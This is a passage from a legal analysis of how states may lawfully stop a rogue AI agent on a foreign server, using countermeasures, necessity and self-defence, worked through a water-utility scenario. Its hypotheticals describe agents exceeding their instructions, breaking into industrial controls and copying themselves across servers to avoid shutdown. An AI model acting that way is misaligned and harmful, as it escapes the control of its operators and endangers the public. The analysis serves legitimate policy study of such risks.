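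A countermeasure cannot take away a third party's legal rights. Mexico taxed certain soft drinks and defended the tax as a countermeasure against American breaches of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. An American company challenged the tax in *Corn Products*. In 2008 the tribunal held that NAFTA gave investors rights separate from those of their governments, so a countermeasure against the United States could not excuse a violation of the company's rights.

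If the United States disables a British server and a French shop's website goes down, the shop loses business, but France probably has no claim. If the server also held the French tax authority's records, France might argue that the operation violated its sovereignty. The United States could not defend itself against that claim by showing that the operation was a valid countermeasure against Britain.

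### Can stopping a private firm's agent "induce" a state to comply?

Article 49 allows countermeasures "only" to induce the responsible state to stop its breach or make reparation. A state cannot use them to punish, and self-protection alone may not be enough to justify them. Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle brought another case about Mexico's soft drink tax, and the tribunal rejected the countermeasures defence because Mexico had not imposed the tax to induce American compliance.

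An American agency that halts a private firm's agent in London to protect the water supply has a similar problem. Britain has no particular interest in keeping the agent running, so halting it would put little pressure on the British government and would mostly do what Britain should be doing itself.

Chatham House argues that direct action can still be lawful. It reads "induce" in Article 49 broadly, to include securing compliance directly, and observes that direct action is sometimes the only way to end a breach. It also says that the Commission treated direct and indirect measures as equivalent in its reports. In 2005, a World Trade Organization panel put more weight on the wording, noting that the article does not mention enforcement.

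The broad reading works best when a state runs the agent, because halting the agent interrupts that state's own wrongful act. It is more strained when the breach is the host state's failure to stop a private firm. The injured state could strengthen its legal position by telling the host government that it will suspend the agent's process at a stated time unless the host does so first. The operation would then be part of an attempt to make the host act, and the injured state should withdraw as soon as the host takes over.

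More conventional countermeasures avoid this difficulty but would take too long. For example, the United States could pressure a government by withholding a payment owed to that government under a treaty, but that would not stop an agent within six hours.

### Demand, notice and urgent measures

Under Article 52, an injured state that plans to take countermeasures must first call on the responsible state to stop the breach or repair the damage. It must also announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The exception for "urgent countermeasures" removes only the duties to give notice and offer to negotiate, so under the text of the Articles, a state must still make the demand in urgent cases.

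The International Law Commission explains the exception to the notice requirement with an example from banking. A state that receives advance notice might withdraw its assets before the injured state can freeze them. A government that runs an AI agent could likewise respond to a warning by copying the agent to another server.

Chatham House lists the United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica as accepting that a prior demand may be unnecessary in exceptional, urgent cases. It concludes that these views have not yet changed the general rule requiring one, but it considers the rule easy to satisfy. A demand needs no special form, and in an emergency the injured state could perhaps act immediately after sending it. A message such as "Your agent is disabling our water controls; stop it now" should be enough if the recipient is running the agent.

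The same message would not be enough if the host state were hearing about a private firm's agent for the first time. Once told of the danger, the host state must have a reasonable chance to respond before it can be in breach. The urgency exception can shorten only the procedure that follows a breach.

A state might try to save time by letting software decide when to respond. Stroppa argues in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that autonomous tools lack the awareness to judge whether another state has acted unlawfully. AI systems have since become much better at weighing complicated evidence, but whether a host state has met its duty depends on what its officials are doing, and the responding state may find that out fastest by phoning them.

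### What does proportionality measure?

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. The comparison covers more than financial loss, and the countermeasure can differ in kind from the breach.

The dispute in the Arbitral Tribunal's *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) began when Pan Am planned to fly passengers from the American west coast to Paris, moving them to a smaller plane in London. France objected that its aviation agreement with the United States did not allow the change of plane. In May 1978, French police surrounded a Pan Am plane in Paris and prevented the passengers from getting off. The United States responded by ordering the suspension of Air France's flights to Los Angeles.

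The American measures were harsher in economic terms, but the tribunal looked beyond the airlines' losses and also considered the threat that France's refusal posed to the wider American policy on air routes, which rested on agreements with many countries. The International Law Commission's *Article 51. Proportionality* recounts that the tribunal found the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". The tribunal admitted that its assessment was very approximate, and one arbitrator had serious doubts about the result.

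The award also illustrates how action against a company can put pressure on a government. In the United Nations' *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, the tribunal observed that airlines are legally distinct from their governments but often work closely with them. France had an obvious interest in Air France's routes, but a host state may have no such interest in a foreign firm that rents a server there.

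Czechoslovakia was less successful. After Hungary abandoned the Danube dams, Czechoslovakia diverted the river on its own territory. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had breached the treaty, but held that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the surrounding environment.

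The two cases suggest that a state harmed by a rogue agent can count the importance of the interest harmed as well as its repair costs. A public water supply is an important interest, and losing it would justify a fairly serious response. But the state must also consider what its response takes from others. Switching off a shared server to stop one program is more like the Danube diversion than suspending the program is, because it removes a resource that many other people are entitled to use.

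A state that attacks a water system commits a graver breach than a state that carelessly fails to stop someone else's attack. Because Article 51 takes gravity into account, a negligent host state should face a milder response than an attacker, even if the harm is the same.

States disagree about whether a response may exceed the injury if nothing smaller would work. Chatham House reports that the United States, Ireland and Japan would consider what is needed to induce compliance, and that Denmark and the Tallinn Manual's experts appear to take a similar view. The International Law Commission's text is stricter, because even a response needed to end the breach must be proportionate to the injury. The stricter approach is safer in cases involving rogue agents, because without it a state could justify shutting down a whole data centre by showing that the agent was hard to find.

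Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, proposes a compromise in which states that respond with autonomous software get some leeway on proportionality if they take feasible precautions. These include mapping the other side's network in advance, having a second system monitor the first, and helping to repair accidental damage. Margulies presents the substantive duty to take such precautions as emerging law. The same precautions would be sensible for human operators, although some states may consider mapping a foreign network in advance a breach of sovereignty.

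### Suspending the agent, deleting it or disabling the server

Under Article 49, a state should "as far as possible" choose a countermeasure that allows it to resume performing its obligation. Read literally, this requirement is met when an American agency deletes an agent from a British server, because the agency can resume respecting British sovereignty once it logs out, even if the agent cannot be restored. But the International Law Commission also discusses whether a measure's effects are reversible, and warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

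Deletion is reversible in practice if someone has a usable copy of the agent. The responder could make a copy before deleting the agent and give it to the host state, which would also preserve evidence. An older backup might not include the agent's latest memory.

The injured state may use an irreversible countermeasure if no effective reversible one is available. According to Stroppa, most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought a state could choose freely between two reversible measures, while a few would have required the one less likely to aggravate the dispute.

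The table covers a case in which the responsible state has committed a breach that threatens the water supply of 400,000 people, and the server is in that state.

| Measure | Can the responder undo it? | Is it likely to be proportionate? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the agent's process | Usually, because someone can restart it, although unsaved work may be lost | Yes, if it affects little besides the attack |
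| Deleting the agent | Only if a complete copy exists | Possibly, if suspension would fail, for example because the agent keeps restarting |
| Disabling the whole server | Usually if the responder only switches it off; perhaps not if it wipes the disks | Doubtful if other customers depend on it; easier to defend if the server runs only the agent |

Countermeasures must be proportionate, and Article 50 also forbids those that involve the threat or use of force or affect fundamental human rights. A responding state therefore could not knowingly cut off a hospital's life-support systems, even to stop the agent. It must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and embassies, including their documents and archives, so an embassy's server would be a particularly bad target.

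Article 53 requires countermeasures to end once the responsible state has stopped its breach and made any reparation it owes. If the host state's authorities take control of the server, the foreign agency should hand over its records, remove its tools and leave, but it doesn't have to restart the agent. The injured state may in principle use countermeasures afterwards to obtain compensation, but it would struggle to justify keeping access to the server for that purpose.

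Countermeasures must also stop if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. This rule will rarely matter during a six-hour emergency, but it could a week later if the injured state is still blocking the server to obtain compensation.

### May other states act for the injured state?

A small country with no agency able to disable an AI agent abroad might ask an ally to do it. If the ally only gives advice while the injured state acts, the injured state can still rely on its own right to take countermeasures. But if the ally enters the foreign server itself, it may breach an obligation to the host state and need its own legal excuse.

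The Articles deliberately leave open whether states other than the injured state may take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves the right of some of these states to take "lawful measures" without specifying whether those include countermeasures. *Third-party countermeasures* describes the article as a last-ditch compromise after strong opposition from a few influential states. In 2001, the International Law Commission found no clearly recognised right to take countermeasures in the collective interest.

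Some states had already taken measures against a state that had not directly injured them. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, European Community members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand adopted trade sanctions at Britain's request. In 1986, the United States suspended South African Airways' landing rights over apartheid, contrary to an aviation treaty. These examples concerned invasion and systematic racial discrimination, so they only weakly support entering a server because a state failed to supervise its data centres.

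Estonia reopened the debate over collective countermeasures in May 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid said that states not directly injured could take countermeasures to support a victim of a cyber operation. France said four months later that international law did not authorise them. In 2020, New Zealand was open to allowing them in limited circumstances at the victim's request. Canada found too little state practice in 2022 to conclude that they were permitted, while Costa Rica accepted them in 2023.

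Estonia's position is appealing because a right that only states with strong cyber agencies can use is of little use to other states. But the position also lets powerful states intervene in more disputes. Until more states accept it, an ally would do better to lend its specialists to the injured state, which should make the demand, choose the measure and direct the work.

### Why firms cannot take countermeasures, and how states may use them

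Stroppa explains that countermeasures excuse breaches between states and that only states may take them. An engineer who hacks into a foreign server cannot defend against a criminal charge by arguing that the host government neglected its duties.

A state can hire a firm to carry out its countermeasure, but the state itself must satisfy every condition. The August programme for vetted American companies could provide skilled staff. However, it targets criminals, and their presence in a country does not prove that the country's government has failed in its duty.

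The state should also give its instructions before the firm acts. If an engineer at the water utility breaks into a server on his own initiative and the United States then adopts the act as its own, it takes on responsibility for it. It would have to show that the intrusion qualified as a countermeasure, even though nobody may have made a demand first. Even proper instructions would not automatically protect the engineer from prosecution abroad.

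### The water utility case under each route

In this scenario, the agent belongs to a private firm in State A and runs on a server in Britain (State B). If Britain is trying to have the agent suspended, the law of countermeasures does not permit the United States to enter the server.

If State A's cyber command is secretly running the agent, the United States can respond to a breach once the agent has disabled the utility's controls. It should first send State A a demand, and may then target the command's computers in State A. Blocking the connection through which the command directs the agent would be proportionate, but would not stop the agent if it could continue alone. The United States could not justify entering the British server as a countermeasure against State A, although Britain might have no legal complaint under its own view of sovereignty.

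If Britain knows about the private firm's agent and refuses to act, the United States could argue that Britain has breached its duty of due diligence. The server would then be in the responsible state, so a countermeasure against it would be directed at the right state. However, neither country accepts that duty as binding in cyberspace.

The argument would be much stronger if the server were in Switzerland, which accepts the duty and recognises that in urgent cases a state may act without first demanding compliance. Suppose Swiss officials received detailed logs, confirmed them and refused to contact the hosting company. The United States could demand action, warn that it would suspend the agent's process in 30 minutes, and then suspend it without touching the rest of the server. The United States would still have to persuade a court that halting the agent was a way of inducing Switzerland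 to comply. Deleting the agent would be unlawful if suspending it was enough.

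## When does necessity permit it, whoever is responsible?

If a private firm has lost control of an agent and the host state is doing its best to help, no state has broken international law, so other states cannot take countermeasures. A state whose essential interests are in grave and imminent peril can still plead necessity to excuse a temporary breach of its obligations. It can do so regardless of who caused the danger, even if the state whose rights it infringes did nothing wrong.

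*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) describes a hypothetical attack on a Norwegian gas pipeline. Malware is making the pressure swing so sharply that the pipe will probably burst within hours. Norwegian specialists trace the traffic to a server near Moscow. They can't tell who owns it, but they could destroy it with malware of their own. To rely on necessity, Norway would not have to show that Russia ran the attack or neglected a duty to stop it.

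A government dealing with a rogue agent is likely to be in a similar position. It may find the agent's server long before it learns who launched the agent, whether anyone intended the attack, or what the host state's officials knew. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to establish whose agents were responsible.

The related plea of distress would rarely help, because it protects only the official who acts and people in that official's care. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, wider emergencies fall under necessity.

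### What Article 25 requires

The Commission wrote Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility in the negative to stress that a plea of necessity is exceptional. A state may not invoke necessity unless its act is the "only way" to protect an "essential interest" from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must also not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the state it affects, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea fails if the obligation in question excludes it or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met all these conditions.

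An interest can be essential even if the state's survival does not depend on it. The commentary says that whether an interest is essential depends on the circumstances, and mentions past claims to protect the environment and the safety of civilians. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) counts clean water, power, food and healthcare as essential interests. It adds that a government's labelling something "critical infrastructure" does not settle whether it is essential. A port might be essential to a country that imports most of its food by sea, but not to one that imports it by road. A label that several states share is better evidence. Christian Schaller notes in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that in 2014 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all listed water as a critical sector.

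The evidence reasonably available at the time must show that the peril is real; officials' fear that something might happen is not enough. The peril must also be severe. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes a threat that would destroy the interest or leave it largely dysfunctional. Germany accepts a less grave threat the more a state's basic functioning depends on the interest.

"Imminent" normally means close in time, but in its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. The Tallinn experts would also let a state act when its last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass. Schaller objects that this makes the plea easy to abuse, because a government can nearly always say that waiting would have been too late. He also points out that malicious code may be there only to spy, or may be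 the first step in a devastating attack.

That objection is especially strong for AI agents. If an agent is idle in a power station's control system, even its operator may not know what it will do next. Its presence alone shouldn't establish a grave peril, but commands it has already sent to shut down equipment probably would. The commentary says that the peril "will not yet have occurred", but Arimatsu and Schmitt argue, sensibly, that a state may still invoke necessity after the harm begins, to prevent further damage.

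Most states that plead necessity fail on the "only way" condition. A lawful alternative, including cooperation with other states, defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient. The plea covers only what is strictly necessary, so it does not excuse deleting an agent if suspending it would be enough. If several measures are about equally likely to work, Arimatsu and Schmitt would require a state to choose the least harmful one. They would require the state to act as a reasonable state would in the same situation, but not to be certain of success.

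The condition about other states' interests can be read as a balancing test or as a fixed limit. According to the commentary, the interest at risk must outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment. But Arimatsu and Schmitt would not allow a state to seriously impair another state's essential interest even to prevent a far greater loss of its own. On that view, a state could not disable a foreign hospital network to save the water supply of a much larger population.

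In 1997 the International Court of Justice included this condition in its list and added that "those conditions reflect customary international law". Schaller, drawing on work by Robert Sloane, doubts that customary law contains the condition, because governments in the older cases seldom weighed one another's interests. That doubt is fair as to the older cases, but a responding state should not rely on it given the Court's statement.

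Some obligations exclude a plea of necessity. Certain treaties on the conduct of war do so expressly, and others by implication, because states wrote them for emergencies. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm (a rule so fundamental that it allows no exceptions), such as the ban on genocide. The ordinary duty to respect another state's sovereignty does not exclude the plea.

### Bombing a tanker, and the cases that failed

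In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, just outside British territorial waters, and began spilling oil that threatened the English coast. After other attempts to deal with the oil had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, although Britain offered no legal justification. It stressed instead that the danger was extreme and said it had tried everything else.

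The tanker is a good comparison for a rogue agent because it was foreign private property that had become dangerous without any state attacking anyone. It is also an easier case, because the ship was already a wreck, anyone could see the oil, and Britain did not have to enter another state's territory to reach it.

Governments have also abused the plea. Germany claimed necessity when it occupied Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. While the Commission was drafting the Articles, several states and scholars objected to including the plea. Lahmann quotes a 1998 comment by Britain, which had itself bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, that the plea "would be open to very serious abuse". Others thought that too little state practice supported it, or that it would favour powerful states. The Commission kept the plea but limited it with conditions.

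Courts have since accepted the plea in principle but usually rejected it on the facts. Hungary abandoned its part of the Danube dams in 1989, saying they endangered its environment. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary had not sufficiently established the dangers, that they were not imminent, and that it had other ways to respond. Hungary had also helped bring about the situation. Even a successful plea would not have settled who should pay. As Paddeu notes in *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity*, Hungary accepted that a state relying on necessity may owe compensation.

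Guinea failed to meet the "only way" condition in 1999. It had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast, and argued that it needed to protect its tax revenue. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that, however essential the revenue was, applying customs law so far out to sea was not the only way to protect it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice was not convinced that building a wall along Israel's chosen route in the occupied Palestinian territory was the only way to protect Israel.

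Most of the case law comes from Argentina's economic collapse. Martinez's *Understanding the Debate over Necessity* reports that foreign investors filed 49 claims against the country, many over emergency measures it took in response to the crisis of 1999 to 2001. In *CMS* (2005), the tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because the country had other options and its own policies had contributed significantly to the crisis. The *Sempra* tribunal reached a similar result in 2007. Between those two decisions, the *LG&E* tribunal excused Argentina for breaches committed from December 2001 to April 2003, but it relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty and used Article 25 only as support.

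These awards are an uncertain guide. A review committee later annulled the *Sempra* award. Alvarez-Jiménez explains in *The interpretation of necessity clauses in bilateral investment treaties* that the committee followed the approach of the *CMS* committee, which had separated the treaty clause from the customary plea. Argentina also had months to choose among economic policies, and Hungary had years to negotiate over its dams. Their failed pleas therefore don't show that a government with six hours to save a water supply would fail, though it may.

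### Which states accept the plea for cyber emergencies?

Lahmann lists seven states that by 2022 had accepted that necessity can apply in a cyber emergency: France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The United States and Britain are not on the list.

Norway's statement comes closest to authorising entry into a server in an innocent country. Norway says that if someone uses infrastructure in a third country for a wrongful cyber operation, the injured state may under certain conditions destroy or disrupt that operation, "even if this violates the territorial sovereignty of the third State". It adds that the injured state does not have to attribute the operation to any particular state.

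Norway's example doesn't quite cover a private firm's accident, because it describes an "internationally wrongful" operation and a firm's agent normally breaches no international obligation. But Norway's general definition of necessity applies to any grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not", so a runaway program should be able to justify the plea if a flood can.

Sweden accepts that the plea of necessity applies to cyber operations under strict conditions, but warns that it will "only rarely be available". The Netherlands treats the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests, and would consider the plea if almost the whole internet became inaccessible. France would consider it for serious attacks that fall short of an armed attack. Germany does not require physical injury, and accepts that large-scale loss of function can be a grave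 peril.

These statements describe what governments might do. In 2017 Schaller knew of no state that had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident, and in 2023 Lahmann still described actual practice as rare. No court has tested any of these positions in a case involving a foreign server.

### A neglected option or a pretext?

Arimatsu and Schmitt think governments have overlooked necessity as a useful plea. A state can invoke it when nobody knows who is attacking, when the attacker is a private group acting alone, or when it is unclear whether the attack breaks international law. Their example is an operation that repeatedly interrupts a country's power for short periods without damaging anything. Some states might not consider that a breach of sovereignty, and so could not take countermeasures, but they could still plead necessity if the interruptions were serious enough.

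Schaller worries that the same flexibility will tempt governments to use necessity as a pretext for interfering with foreign computers. Cyber incidents develop quickly and their sources are hard to identify, so one state may mistake another's emergency response for an attack and retaliate. An AI agent makes this more likely. Engineers in the host state may see two intruders on the same server and be unable to tell which is the agent and which is the foreign agency trying to stop it.

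Schaller's remedy is a set of agreed procedures, based on the convention adopted in 1969 after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. That convention requires a coastal state to consult the other states affected before it acts against a stricken ship, to keep its measures proportionate, and to pay compensation if they are not. In extreme urgency, the state may act without consulting anyone first. Schaller suggests that states begin with a voluntary code for cyber emergencies, because a binding treaty would take a long time. Agreed procedures would make honest use of the plea easier to recognise, though a government looking for a pretext could also follow them.

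Other critics think the plea is too hard to use. Paddeu and Waibel (2022), in *Necessity 20 Years On*, call the "only way" condition unduly strict and virtually impossible to prove. With hindsight, judges can almost always think of something else the government might have done. As Lahmann summarises their argument, tribunals have also examined Argentina's measures one at a time, although an economic crisis needs several measures together and no single one could be the only way out. Martins Paparinskis has suggested that practice might move towards asking whether a state used "reasonable means".

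Lahmann agrees about hindsight but doubts that loosening the condition is wise. He argues that the problem of combined measures matters less for cyber incidents because they usually have a single source, which specialists can in principle identify and which can be stopped in only a few ways. In the pipeline scenario, that source is one server.

To limit the use of the necessity plea, Lahmann wants governments to prepare emergency plans that move from mild measures to intrusive ones. A state would first disconnect the affected parts of its network, repair the flaw or switch to backups. It would also notify the host state before entering a foreign server, unless it had strong reasons to think this would be futile or make matters worse. If a state openly followed such a plan, a court should give it the benefit of the doubt, even if later analysis found that a milder measure would have worked.

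This is a good answer to the problem of hindsight, since the plan would be evidence of what officials believed at the time. But because the state writes the plan itself, a court should give little weight to one that allows ten minutes for every lawful measure and then authorises an intrusion.

### What if the agent copies itself?

Lahmann's argument about a single source is weaker against an agent that can copy itself. Suppose the agent attacking the water utility has copies on servers in London, Nairobi and Singapore, and any of them can continue if the others stop. Suspending the London copy alone would not save the water supply, so a court that examined each suspension separately would find that none of them protected anything. Paddeu and Waibel criticise this mistake in the Argentine cases. The court should instead ask whether suspending all three copies was the only way to save the water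 supply.

The United States would still have to justify itself to Britain, Kenya and Singapore individually. If Kenya could suspend the Nairobi copy in time, the Americans could not enter that server just because they preferred to handle all three themselves. They would also have to consider whether they had found every copy. OpenAI took ten days to shut down every known copy of one model family on its own computers. If a fourth copy probably exists, the operation is less likely to succeed and harder to justify, unless suspending the known copies would give the utility enough time to recover.

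The copies may still have a single source other than a server. If they all call the same model through one account, the model provider can stop them by closing it. Closing the account is lawful, so the plea of necessity fails if the provider is willing to act in time. An agent that runs a downloaded model on many machines has no such account, and someone would have to halt each copy separately. Lahmann's argument therefore works mainly for agents that depend on a provider.

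### Does poor security count as contribution?

A state loses the plea of necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency, but not if its contribution was merely incidental or peripheral. The Tallinn experts thought that failing to protect one's own computer systems would not bar the plea. Lahmann finds their reasons unclear. He notes that since 2004 the UN General Assembly has called on states to protect critical information systems, and that in 2015 government experts made this one of the UN's voluntary norms. He would deny the plea to a state whose complete negligence helped cause the emergency.

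Lahmann's view is more persuasive, provided that the bar for losing the necessity plea is high. A state should not lose the plea over one unpatched computer, because nobody achieves perfect security, but it might if it ignored years of warnings that anyone on the internet could reach the pumps. Paddeu and Waibel would require some fault by the state, such as negligence. Lahmann sees this requirement as a protection for poorer states, which would otherwise lose the plea more often because they can afford less security.

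The fault must also be the state's own. A private water company's weak passwords are not automatically the state's fault, although the state may have failed to regulate the company. A utility that is a city department is part of the state, so its carelessness is the state's fault.

Licensing the agent would usually be too remote to count as contributing to the emergency. If American regulators had approved the agent for general sale, they would have contributed only in the loose sense that the emergency might not have happened without their approval. The answer might change if they had known that the agent tended to break into industrial controls. A tribunal might also take a broader view, as the one in *CMS* did when it counted government policies that had evolved during the 1990s as part of Argentina's contribution.

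Using the agent is more serious. Suppose a city's water department had installed the agent to manage its pumps, given it the passwords and ignored signs that it was exceeding its instructions. The United States would struggle to claim that it had not contributed substantially to the emergency. It would also struggle if a government laboratory had released the agent by accident. This is harsh on the residents, who did nothing wrong, but Article 25 makes no exception for them. To disable the agent, the United States would need the host state's consent or another legal justification.

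### May unaffected states help?

In the pipeline scenario, Norway lacks the code to get into the server near Moscow, but the United States may have it. Lahmann does not think the United States could destroy the server on Norway's behalf, because only a state that is itself in an emergency should be able to plead necessity. The United States might still be able to give Norway the code.

Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for knowingly helping another state to commit a wrongful act. The United States is therefore not responsible under this rule for helping Norway if necessity makes Norway's act lawful. If necessity only excuses Norway, the act remains wrongful, and the excuse does not protect the United States.

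Lawyers disagree about whether necessity merely excuses a wrongful act or prevents it from being wrongful. Helmut Aust would treat it as an excuse because, unlike self-defence and countermeasures, it does not respond to anything the affected state has done. Lahmann sees good arguments on both sides but finds it hard to reconcile Aust's view with the text, which lists necessity among the circumstances that preclude wrongfulness. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that states with weak cyber capabilities would benefit from following the text. They also warn that if other states may not help a state that pleads necessity, victims will be tempted to call an incident an armed attack, since the law clearly permits collective self-defence.

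The text supports lending tools and information, but it can be hard to tell helping from taking over. If American staff provide the code, decide when to use it and run it themselves, the United States is acting for itself and needs its own excuse. It also can't avoid responsibility by deliberately not asking what the code is for.

An unaffected state might have its own plea of necessity if the agent threatened an essential interest of the international community as a whole, which the commentary says Article 25 can protect. An agent disabling hospitals in dozens of countries might pose such a threat, but one disabling a single town's water supply would not.

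An offer of help from another state can also defeat the victim state's plea of necessity. Most of the Tallinn experts thought the victim must accept such help if it would provide a lawful solution. A minority would have considered only what the victim could do by itself. The majority's view better fits the commentary, which counts cooperation with other states among the alternatives.

### The water utility, condition by condition

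In the water utility case, the server is in Britain and six hours remain. The table is based on the assumption that an American agency would suspend only the agent's process. If Britain maintains that remote entry does not breach any rule of sovereignty, the United States may not need to plead necessity. The analysis in the table would still apply if the server were in a country that takes the opposite view.

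| Condition | Does the United States meet it? |
|---|---|
| Essential interest | Yes, because 400,000 people depend on the supply |
| Grave and imminent peril | Yes, if the logs and the plant's readings show that the supply will fail |
| Only way | Not at first, but possibly as the deadline approaches |
| No serious impairment of another state's essential interest | Yes, unless something vital in Britain depends on the process |
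| Obligation does not exclude the plea | Probably, because respect for sovereignty is not that kind of obligation |
| No contribution | Yes, unless serious negligence by American authorities let the agent in |

The "only way" condition is difficult to apply because the answer changes by the hour. At the start, the United States can ask Britain for help and the utility can apply to an English judge, so the United States cannot plead necessity. Suppose the American agency needs 20 minutes to suspend the agent and the utility then needs 40 minutes to regain control of the plant. The agency would have to act at least an hour before the supply fails. If there is no court order by then and British officials cannot promise one in time, entering the server may be the only way left.

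If the officials say they expect an order in half an hour, the United States must decide whether to trust them. If it waits and the order is late, the supply will be lost. A court should ask what a reasonable government would have believed at that moment, and a record of every call and reply would be the best evidence. The agency can prepare while it waits, as long as it does not enter the server to do so.

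The plea of necessity fails if the hosting company agrees to suspend the account, even if it wants a large payment first, because a lawful alternative still counts when it is expensive. The plea becomes available again if the company promises to act but has not done so by the last moment when intervening would help.

The plea would also fail if staff could disconnect the controls and work the valves by hand, because the United States would then have a lawful way to keep the water running, however exhausting and costly. If staff could supply only the hospitals and half of the homes this way, the danger would be smaller but might still be grave. The United States would then have to show that tankers and bottled water could not cover the rest.

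Now suppose that the agent is copying customers' bank details and the water supply is in no danger. Even if the theft harms a great many people and nobody else can stop it, it does not threaten a basic function of the state. The plea of necessity therefore fails, because no essential interest is in grave peril.

If the agent is copying the passwords to the pumps, the theft could be a first step towards cutting off the water. To invoke necessity, the United States would need evidence that the agent was about to use the passwords, and it could remove most of the danger by changing them.

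## May a state use force or cut off shared networks to stop an agent?

A state may use force on another state's territory only if that state consents, the UN Security Council authorises it, or the acting state is defending itself against an armed attack. Suspending one process on a foreign server would rarely count as force. But if an agent has spread to many countries, governments may consider destroying data centres or cutting off shared networks, which is much harder to justify.

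### When does a cyber operation amount to force or an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, so a state may suffer unlawful force without gaining a right to respond with force. The United States, however, maintains that any illegal use of force can trigger the right to self-defence.

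Whether an operation is a prohibited use of force depends on its effects, not the weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, gives the example of software that attacks air traffic control and makes planes crash, which is clearly force. A growing number of states would include an operation that disables computers or deletes data, if the effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway and a few others would also include widespread economic harm. Buchan considers this too broad, because the ban is aimed at violence. He also thinks trivial harm falls outside the ban, but states are divided on this.

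According to Buchan, merely placing attack software on a foreign server is not a use of force, but wiping a hospital's computers or making a data centre overheat until it burns could be.

No clear line separates force from an armed attack. *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) explains that states compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a conventional attack. The comparison is weak if the water supply to 400,000 people fails for an afternoon, but much stronger if it fails for a week and hospital patients die.

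An agent might also cause many small outages, none grave enough on its own. O'Meara finds some support, including from the European Union, for counting connected operations from the same source together, but the law is unsettled.

### Can an accident be an armed attack?

Most writers think a state breaches the ban on force only if it acts intentionally, but they disagree about what it must intend. Under the strictest version, the state must intend to hit the particular target that was hit. A more popular version requires an intention to use force against the state that suffers it. The loosest requires only an intention to use force against someone, so a missile fired at one country that lands in another is still a breach. A government laboratory that was only testing an agent's hacking skills would have none of these intentions.

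Buchan rejects all three. When an American aircraft using an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China called the bombing a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran argued that even a mistaken identification would have been grossly negligent and unlawful. Buchan adds that none of the recent national statements on cyber operations requires intent. He fears that requiring it would let a state escape responsibility whenever its AI system malfunctioned. He would require only that the state's conduct caused the harm.

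There is little evidence for this conclusion, though it is attractive. China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", which might exclude an agent's actions that nobody could have foreseen.

Buchan's argument concerns the ban on force, and the question of intent arises separately under the right of self-defence. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had aimed its alleged attacks specifically at the United States, which suggests that intent matters. Most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts thought intent irrelevant to whether an armed attack has occurred. Their view is more practical for a victim, who cannot establish within six hours what an operator intended. But a government that learns the attack is an accident can usually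 expect the operator's country to help, and an offer of help makes force harder to justify.

### Does an attack need a state behind it?

Article 51 doesn't specify who must carry out the armed attack. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another. Supporters of a wider right point out that the Security Council had affirmed the right of self-defence after al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001. Most of the Tallinn experts also accepted that a non-state group could commit an armed attack by computer. O'Meara considers the question unresolved because state practice is mixed.

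Even the wider view fits a rogue agent poorly. Governments developed it for organised groups that choose to attack, but a company that loses control of a test has not chosen to attack. If nobody can find the operator, there may be no known group to respond to.

O'Meara argues that self-defence requires positive identification of the attacker, and that force is unlawful without it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged from the exercise as a key requirement for shaping international responses. A responder that knows only which process is doing the damage might still plead necessity, but on O'Meara's account it could not claim self-defence.

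### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

A private group whose attack counts as an armed attack might be operating from a country that had no part in it. Some states claim that the victim may use force there without the host state's consent if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the threat. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* traces the idea to the law of neutrality, under which a neutral country must not let either side in a war use its territory as a base. An early example is the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces attacked a ship in American territory that was helping Canadian rebels.

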